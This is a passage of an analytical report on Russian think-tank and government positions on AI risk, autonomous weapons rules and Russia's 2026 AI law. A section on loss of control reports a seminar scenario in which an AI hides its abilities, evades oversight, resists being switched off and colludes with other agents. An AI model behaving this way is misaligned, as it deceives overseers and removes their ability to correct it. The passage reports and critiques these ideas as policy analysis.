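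### Misuse by people

Fedorov told RIAC that AI is a tool with no "I", and that people decide whether to use it for good or evil. He called stories about machine dictators fairy tales that distract from real threats. He said strong AI would not appear for another 50 to 100 years, "if at all". Kolonin was already less sure in 2021, reporting that some researchers expected large models to lead to superhuman AI in the not-too-distant future. Progress since then has made Fedorov's estimate very hard to defend.

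Fedorov's argument against giving rights to machines does not depend on the date. He says that if the law holds a robot responsible for damage, the court can only switch it off or wipe its memory, while the person who created it keeps the profit. Karliuk had considered the same possibility more calmly in the working paper. Fedorov also imagines a drone that burns down someone's flat to protect another drone, under a "techno-racist regime" in which a group of people is still in control.

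At the time, Fedorov was helping to draft UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. He said some countries had wanted to call AI a "quasi-member of society", and he and his allies had kept the phrase out. Russia's committee on AI for UNESCO had held its founding meeting at the Foreign Ministry, according to Skoltech (2020). Fedorov's account of the UNESCO talks is therefore closer to official diplomacy than most of what RIAC publishes on AI, although his forecasts are his own.

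Evgeny Pashentsev's columns on malicious use of AI present his own research. The first follows his December 2021 report, for which he surveyed nineteen experts from ten countries. The second follows a December 2022 report, with twenty-five experts from twelve countries. The Russian Foundation for Basic Research (a state fund) and the Vietnam Academy of Social Sciences paid for the project, which was about Northeast Asia. Pashentsev (2021) writes in *Experts on the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the region was chosen because its leading countries are advanced in AI and have acute disagreements with one another.

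Pashentsev is mainly concerned with "psychological security", which AI can threaten by helping someone manipulate what people think and feel. In a 2019 article, written when he worked at the Diplomatic Academy, he and his co-author Bazarkina treated international terrorists as one group that might use AI in this way. He returned to the subject in 2024 in RIAC's *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security*, an analysis based on a report about the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Pashentsev coordinated the ten researchers from three countries who prepared that report.

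RIAC's summary of one of the columns includes a call for states, especially the technologically advanced ones, to cooperate against "anti-social actors". Governments could probably agree to cooperate against terrorists, but agreement is much harder when a government is itself behind the disinformation. The surveys are useful for learning what specialists worry about, but Pashentsev chose the respondents, so the answers cannot show how common a view is among experts in general.

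### Loss of control

Kortunov comes closest to the fears in the working paper. Most of his 2025 article is about that year's Paris summit, where sixty-one countries signed a declaration on AI and the United States and Britain refused. He concluded that the real divide lay between the "Anglo-Saxon world" and everyone else. That divide proved less firm than he thought. Within a year, Tamarovich reports, the United States had joined China, Russia and 88 other countries in endorsing the New Delhi declaration, though it still rejected global governance of AI.

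At the end, Kortunov writes of an "existential AI challenge" to humanity and calls public oversight an essential but perhaps insufficient safeguard against a "rise of the machines". He does not explain how machines might rise or what the public would need to see to stop them. Kolonin mentions the dispute over whether anyone should build conscious AI, but in 2021 he did not return to his earlier warning about systems that set their own goals.

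Sorted by the risk that each author stresses most, the texts look like this:

| Author | Date | Format | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lissovolik | Probably late 2019 | Comment, republished | Dependence: gap between rich and poor countries |
| Fedorov | Summer 2020 | Interview | Misuse |
| Kolonin | Around the end of 2021 | Analysis | Dependence |
| Pashentsev | After his December 2021 report | Column | Misuse |
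| Pashentsev | After his December 2022 report | Column | Misuse |
| Pashentsev | 2024 | Analysis | Misuse |
| Kortunov | March 2025 | Article, republished | Division over rules; loss of control in the closing lines |
| Martirosyan | Around September 2025 | Analysis | Dependence |
| Tamarovich | Spring 2026 | Analysis | Dependence |
| Bordachev and colleagues | 2025 or 2026 | Notice of a report, republished | None singled out |

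Ten texts in more than six years are too few to show a trend. Pashentsev wrote three of the four on misuse, so without his work the table would have only one text on that subject. AI is also a small part of RIAC's writing on technology. Only two of the first dozen entries on RIAC's technology page in April 2026 were plainly about AI; the others included pieces on the Moon, digital finance and mining.

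Some Russian experts outside RIAC have similar priorities. Yakovenko, writing for the website Forpost (2025), reports that experts compare the likely impact of AGI to that of nuclear weapons, but the danger he describes is that the winner of the race could shift the world's economic balance of power. Shtrykova and Fyodorov emphasise neocolonialism, lost sovereignty, biased models and military use. They mention that military AI may behave unpredictably, and that researchers found in 2017 that AI could learn to lie to its user, but they do not combine these points into a scenario where people lose control.

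Shtrykova and Fyodorov's review is a weak guide to Russian opinion because only three of its nineteen references are Russian. These are a news item, an article by two Russian experts on the war in Iran, and a piece by Maria Zakharova, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman. Zakharova writes that developing countries risk depending on foreigners to tune algorithms as well as to supply equipment, an idea close to Karelov's AI neocolonialism. They quote her as evidence of "the Russian point of view", which makes it hard to tell experts' opinions from the ministry's.

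Pomozova and Litvak take loss of control more seriously. They regard an AGI that subjugates or eliminates humanity as the most catastrophic speculation, but they also write that AI might make destructive decisions nobody intended. They argue that no one can guarantee military AI will obey its commanders as long as AI systems remain black boxes.

The most detailed warning came at a seminar that the PIR Center, a Russian think tank known for its work on nuclear non-proliferation, held with MGIMO in December 2025. According to PIR Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of International Security* (2025), Yulia Tseshkovskaya, a member of the centre's advisory board, said that a system which realised it had surpassed human intelligence might hide the fact. It would then improve itself repeatedly, faster than people could follow, and by the time they noticed it might be too late to intervene.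 She added that a system could misinterpret the goals people gave it, or develop intermediate goals that conflict with human values. A standard example of such an intermediate goal is avoiding being switched off, because a system that is off cannot finish its task.

Kolonin wrote in 2018 that such a system would be faster than people and better at predicting events. In Tseshkovskaya's scenario it also deceives people, which is a serious problem for Kortunov's public oversight because the public can't oversee what is hidden from it. The system would need a reason to hide its abilities, and it would have to fool everyone who tests it. The centre's account of the seminar includes no experimental evidence for either condition.

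A student asked whether several AI agents could keep one another in check. Tseshkovskaya replied that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, considers this ineffective because if one agent had hidden goals, the others might detect them when people did not, and decide to cooperate.

Another student asked whether Russia has a broad debate on AI regulation like the one in the West. Tseshkovskaya said that it does, but that the debate is "more closed". She cited the AI Alliance, an industry group that had developed a plan for regulating AI until 2030, and said that Russian developers speak in public less often. If she is right, published articles understate how much Russian specialists discuss the risks of AI. But the debate she described was about regulation, with proposals from the companies that would have to follow the rules, so it is weak evidence that specialists spend much time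 on loss of control.

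## Military AI and international rules: RIAC's authors and the Russian government

In RIAC's 2018 working paper, one author called for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and another gave reasons for limits, but Russia has told the UN since 2024 that it sees no convincing case for a ban or limits. The council's authors and the government are much closer on civilian AI, because both worry about depending on technology from a few countries.

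### The working paper on weapons

Kolonin proposes an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and international measures to check that states comply, in one item of a list at the end of his chapter in Working Paper 44. He does not explain how the checks would work. A drone that picks its own targets and one that a soldier steers may differ only in their software, so inspecting them from the outside would reveal little. The home-printed assassin drones he worried about would be even harder to find.

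Scheftelowitsch does not call for a ban. He points out that weapons with some autonomy were already in service. Close-range air and missile defences fire without a human decision because operators react too slowly, and modern anti-ship missiles can divide targets among themselves by importance. He expected the next step to be robotic vehicles that recognise a target, follow it and decide to strike it.

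In 2018 the best-known case against such weapons was the ethical one made by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a complete ban. Scheftelowitsch thinks this is too narrow and adds two arguments about strategic stability, citing a 2017 article by Altmann and Sauer. The first is that autonomous systems could escalate a conflict beyond anyone's control. He gives no example, but one might be two countries' armed drones patrolling the same border. If one drone misreads a movement and fires, the other may fire back before an officer on either side understands what has happened.

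He also argues that nobody can control exports of program code the way they can control exports of cruise missiles. Other countries can see when a state sells a missile, and physics limits how far it can fly. The same algorithms also have civilian uses, and scientists, who depend on international cooperation and large conferences, would resist limits on research or publication. This is a good reason to worry about the spread of autonomous weapons, but also a reason to doubt that a treaty could stop it.

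Scheftelowitsch gives three reasons why the talks under the CCW, the UN weapons convention, had produced no commitments by early 2018. States found it hard to define an autonomous weapon, some air defences already in use might count as one, and governments did not want to give up a promising technology. All three still apply to Russia's position in 2026.

The unsigned introduction is gloomier about the law. Its writer says that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have their own treaties, while military AI remains in a "grey zone" of international law. The writer thinks the temptation to get ahead is too strong for states to take humanitarian considerations seriously. Karelov's chapter on the race between states supports this pessimism and makes Kolonin's ban look less achievable.

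RIAC also co-organised a session for an industry audience, called "Artificial Intelligence and Global Security", at the OpenTalks.AI 2.0 conference in Moscow. The conference ran from 7 to 9 February, probably in 2018, since Kortunov and Timofeev appear under the titles they held that year. Timofeev moderated, and Kortunov spoke alongside Ulvi Kasimov, chairman of IQ One; Esther Dyson, a board member of Yandex; Eugeny Kuznetsov, who represented Singularity University in Russia; and Olga Afanasyeva, chief operating officer of the AI company GoodAI. One of the session's two themes was the ethical use of AI to avoid a new arms race. RIAC's short notice lists the themes and speakers but not their arguments, so it shows that the council was interested in the problem but not which solution it preferred.

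### Russia's definition of an autonomous weapon

In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the Russian Federation defines a lethal autonomous weapons system as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that carries out combat and support missions "without any involvement of the operator". The phrase "other than ordnance" excludes munitions, which may well include loitering munitions, the drones that circle over an area and then crash into a target. "Fully autonomous" excludes any system in which an operator does part of the job, even if the machine chooses the target.

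Russia also insists that states should not define LAWS by their functions alone, which the usual definition does by referring to how a weapon selects and attacks targets. Russia does not want existing highly automated systems put in a special category that requires limits, because it regards their automation as the source of their accuracy.

Probably no weapon now in use would meet the Russian definition. Iulia Zhdanova, a Russian diplomat in Vienna, referred in February 2025 to "the absence of working models for LAWS". If she is right, a ban on LAWS as Russia defines them would not require any army to give up weapons it already has. Kolonin presumably meant his ban to do more, since he thought simple assassin drones were already a danger.

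Russian forces may be getting closer to meeting the definition, however. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia is moving step by step towards autonomous decision-making, particularly in front-line units.

### What Russia means by human control

Russia's 2024 submission calls human control an important constraint and requires that an operator "or the upper-level control system" be able to intervene and switch a weapon off. The second option appears to allow one machine to supervise another. The requirement is also in some tension with a definition that rules out any involvement of the operator, unless "involvement" means only taking part in the mission and not the power to stop it.

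Russia would let states choose their own forms of human control, which need not be direct. Its list includes limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an operation, as well as training, testing and reliable design. It also includes control over the manufacture and disposal of parts. If a commander sent a drone to attack armoured vehicles within ten square kilometres for two hours, those limits could count as human control on Russia's terms, even if nobody watched the drone after launch or approved any particular strike. Russia separately recommends that an operator monitor such systems continuously, but only as one of several measures that "could be effective" against risk.

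Many supporters of new rules want a common standard of "meaningful human control". Russia calls the phrase inappropriate, saying that it has no general relation to law and politicises the debate. Without a common standard, though, each government decides for itself whether its control is good enough.

Russia is clearer about responsibility. It holds that the official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use is answerable for that use, and that developers and manufacturers are responsible for their own decisions. This sensibly addresses the fear that nobody would be to blame for a machine's mistake, but it leaves open what happens if the official could not have foreseen the mistake.

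### Military AI more broadly

Russia's 2025 submission extends almost the same position, often in the same words, to all weapons that use AI. It also states that in 2022 the Russian armed forces adopted a concept for developing and using such weapons. It adds "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" to the list of unwelcome terms.

Kolonin, by contrast, had wanted governments to fund explainable AI. Russia objects to explainability as a category in international talks, but this does not prevent its own engineers from working on it. Its rejection of "reliability" is odd, since increased reliability comes first in its own list of ways to exercise control. Russia seems willing to adopt these qualities as national practice but not to let other states judge whether it has achieved them.

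Russia explained the suspicion behind this in a June 2026 paper. Western states promote principles for the "responsible" military use of AI, and Russia asks who would decide whether a country's use is responsible. It expects the leading countries to write rules that restrict "undesirable" countries but not themselves. The concern is reasonable for a country well behind the leaders, but it is as much a reason to help write the rules as to postpone them. Russia prefers to postpone them, and calls talks on restrictions premature until states agree on basic terms, including the definition of AI.

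Russia is also particular about where these talks happen:

| Forum | Russia's view |
|---|---|
| CCW expert group | Best place for LAWS and much of military AI; should continue after 2026 |
| UN Disarmament Commission | Ideally suited to a wider dialogue on military AI |
| Conference on Disarmament | Already deadlocked; a new subject would make it worse |
| New UN working group | Impractical while the UN is short of money |
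| Summits on "responsible" military AI | Destructive, because membership is limited |
| Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) | No relevant expertise; would undermine the other talks |

In *Responsible military use of new and emerging technologies*, a statement to the OSCE's forum on military security, Zhdanova (2025) accepted one discussion there for "enlightenment" but warned that any attempt to repeat it would fail to gain consensus. She said states might eventually develop treaties or non-binding instruments, as long as "responsible behaviour" was not their only basis.

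The CCW group works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and the Disarmament Commission only makes recommendations. The forums Russia prefers are therefore unlikely to produce a binding rule that it opposes.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia argues that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons. Armies must distinguish civilians from soldiers, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions before an attack, whatever weapon they use. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. Russia notes that the article does not prescribe a review method or require states to publish the results, and it wants both to remain up to each state.

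It adds that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful to civilians, because machines may aim better and do not get tired or frightened. In both submissions, Russia lists an operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the sources of harm that machines could reduce. A machine without such attitudes might remove the prejudice that can lead a soldier to kill civilians, but it might also remove the moral objections that can lead a soldier to refuse an unlawful order.

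Gerald Mako tests Russia's claims against the war in Ukraine in *No New Rules Needed* (2026), a post on the legal blog of the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy. (The views are Mako's own.) Some of Russia's small drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed and keeps the operator in control throughout the flight. In principle, this allows the timely intervention that Russia recommends. Yet according to Mako, Russian forces have used these drones to hunt civilians deliberately. Civilian casualties from short-range drones rose by 120% in 2025, to 577 killed and 3,288 injured.

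Zhdanova had already called accusations of irresponsible Russian drone use unfounded or fabricated. She accused Ukraine of the same crime, arguing that its operators could see on their screens whom they were killing. Mako considers Ukraine's use of AI more restrained and generally lawful.

Mako's evidence counts strongly against the idea that human control and good technology will make an army obey the law. It is a weaker case for new rules on autonomy, because a person was choosing the targets. A treaty requiring meaningful human control would not necessarily have banned a cable-guided drone. The more serious problem with Russia's argument is that it relies on states to apply existing law in good faith but lets them keep their weapons reviews secret, so other countries would have to trust Russia's word that it complies.

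### The November 2026 conference

Russia's preference for consensus affected the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. On the opening day, Russia held up proceedings in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority then supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. Opponents weakened the text over the following days. Around two o'clock on the last night, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three both had been removed. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether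 it would be binding.

Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates repeated in the corridors, but other coverage supports the outline of this account. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) names Russia among the countries stalling the talks, and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that 128 countries will continue talks until 2028 after Russia blocked formal negotiations. Løvold describes the United States as weakening the text too, and Mako places both Russia and the United States among the "traditionalists" who think existing law is enough.

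### Kozyulin on bans and inspections

Vadim Kozyulin, of the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, holds views on weapons close to the official position. At an April 2026 seminar reported by the PIR Center (2026), whose executive board he sits on, he said it was impossible to ban LAWS or stop their development. He thought they could comply with humanitarian law and that people remained responsible for what the weapons did. He hoped the CCW could become the best forum, although he admitted that international discussion had stagnated.

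Russia's submissions treat existing law as sufficient, whereas Kozyulin said that states still needed to determine whether it was. Yulia Tseshkovskaya, who had warned at an earlier seminar about systems that hide their abilities, commented on his talk. She said that AI could mistake a civilian object for a military one, and that more capable systems would find cleverer ways around restrictions. If she is right, limits on a weapon's targets would control it less dependably than Russia assumes.

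In October 2026 Kozyulin discussed proposals for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. RT, a Russian state broadcaster, reports that he considered such an agency unlikely because verification would be technically almost impossible. The most advanced work may be secret, AI has many users and spreads quickly, and the same product can have civilian and military uses in many different systems.

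These are serious objections to Kolonin's idea of a ban with checks, and they resemble Scheftelowitsch's point about code. They apply less well to training the largest models, which takes enormous numbers of chips in data centres. If two countries have about 90% of the computing infrastructure, as Tamarovich reported for RIAC, inspectors could start with a fairly small number of buildings. Both governments would have to let them in, and the inspections would do nothing about a small model already copied onto a drone.

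### Civilian AI

President Vladimir Putin sounded more eager for rules than his diplomats did. According to RT, he told the Valdai Discussion Club on 1 October 2026 that it would be very good to develop rules for AI in time and in the interests of all humanity. He also called digital totalitarianism inhuman and a dead end. He proposed no particular rule in these remarks. Seven weeks later, Russia's delegation in Geneva would not accept the word "negotiate" in reference to weapons.

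At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov called it alarming that the United States and China had 90% of AI capacity, according to Vedomosti's *В МИДе считают настораживающей концентрацию 90% ИИ-мощностей всего в двух странах* (2026). The complaint is notable because Russia increasingly relies on China for technology. Alimov told the state news agency RIA Novosti that AI should serve all countries, not a narrow group of states and corporations.

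In October Alimov objected to the American government's plan to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". President Donald Trump, announcing the change, had said that "artificial" suggested the technology was not real. In Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Alimov called the change a departure from the principle that people should keep control over significant decisions. He then discussed American dominance, sanctions and the digital divide. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, but Trump was renaming the whole field. Alimov's remarks are therefore weak evidence of whether the Foreign Ministry fears that such a system could escape human control.

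Russia's main domestic answer to dependence is Federal Law No. 243-FZ of 26 July 2026, the country's first federal law on AI. It covers models with at least a billion parameters. The law firm Denuo's note *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the adopted text as a framework that mainly encourages developers. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* explains the two privileged categories the law creates. A "sovereign" model must be fully reproducible and remain under a Russian developer's control throughout its life. A "national" model may include foreign components with open licences. Both must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and pass a government check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

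The government will decide which sectors may use only these models. According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), the general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and the developers' obligations follow on 1 March 2027. Models already in use in a restricted sector by then may remain in use until September 2032 if their data stays in Russia. The state had not yet set penalties.

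Safety is one of the law's stated aims, but the main requirements for the two categories concern ownership, location and values. Later regulations could add tests for dangerous behaviour. According to Interfax (2026), the definition of a large model refers to targets that a human operator sets, whereas in 2018 Kolonin feared a system that sets its own.

The law does not provide the chips that AI requires. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, cites a report that Russian imports of graphics processors and other AI chips in 2024 were 84% below their pre-war level. In May 2026 Sberbank, the state-controlled bank behind GigaChat, said it was looking for Chinese chips. Russia also wants to sell its models to countries that cannot afford to build their own, but a buyer whose model runs on a Russian server would simply depend on Russia instead of the United States.

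### Agreement and influence

| Question | RIAC's authors | Russian government |
|---|---|---|
| New limits on LAWS | Kolonin wants a ban; Scheftelowitsch gives reasons for limits | No convincing reason for either |
| Existing law | "Grey zone", according to the introduction to Working Paper 44 | Sufficient |
| Escalation | One of Scheftelowitsch's two main concerns | Not mentioned in the three UN papers |
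| Armed groups and criminals | Kolonin fears home-made assassin drones | States should deny them access |
| Checking algorithms | Kolonin wants independent international audits | Military: states regulate themselves; civilian: a government check |
| Concentrated computing power | Martirosyan and Tamarovich see a risk of dependence | Alimov calls it alarming |
| Technological independence | Kolonin wants Russian software, hardware and data | An aim of the 2026 law |

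The last two rows are weak evidence that the ministry listens to RIAC. Tamarovich published the 90% figure in spring 2026, a few months before Alimov used it, and also recommended adapting open foreign models, which the "national" category allows. But Alimov was quoting an existing statistic, which both men could have found elsewhere. Sanctions and a shortage of chips would also have pushed the government towards foreign open models without a think tank's advice. A draft that cited Tamarovich, or an official who credited RIAC, would be much better evidence.

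The disagreement over weapons is more informative about the council's independence. RIAC published Kolonin's call for a ban on LAWS in 2018, while the foreign minister chaired its board of trustees. But that was more than five years before Russia's 2024 submission, and before the full-scale war in Ukraine made drones so important to the Russian army. The call is therefore much weaker evidence of what the council would print now than of what it was willing to print then.
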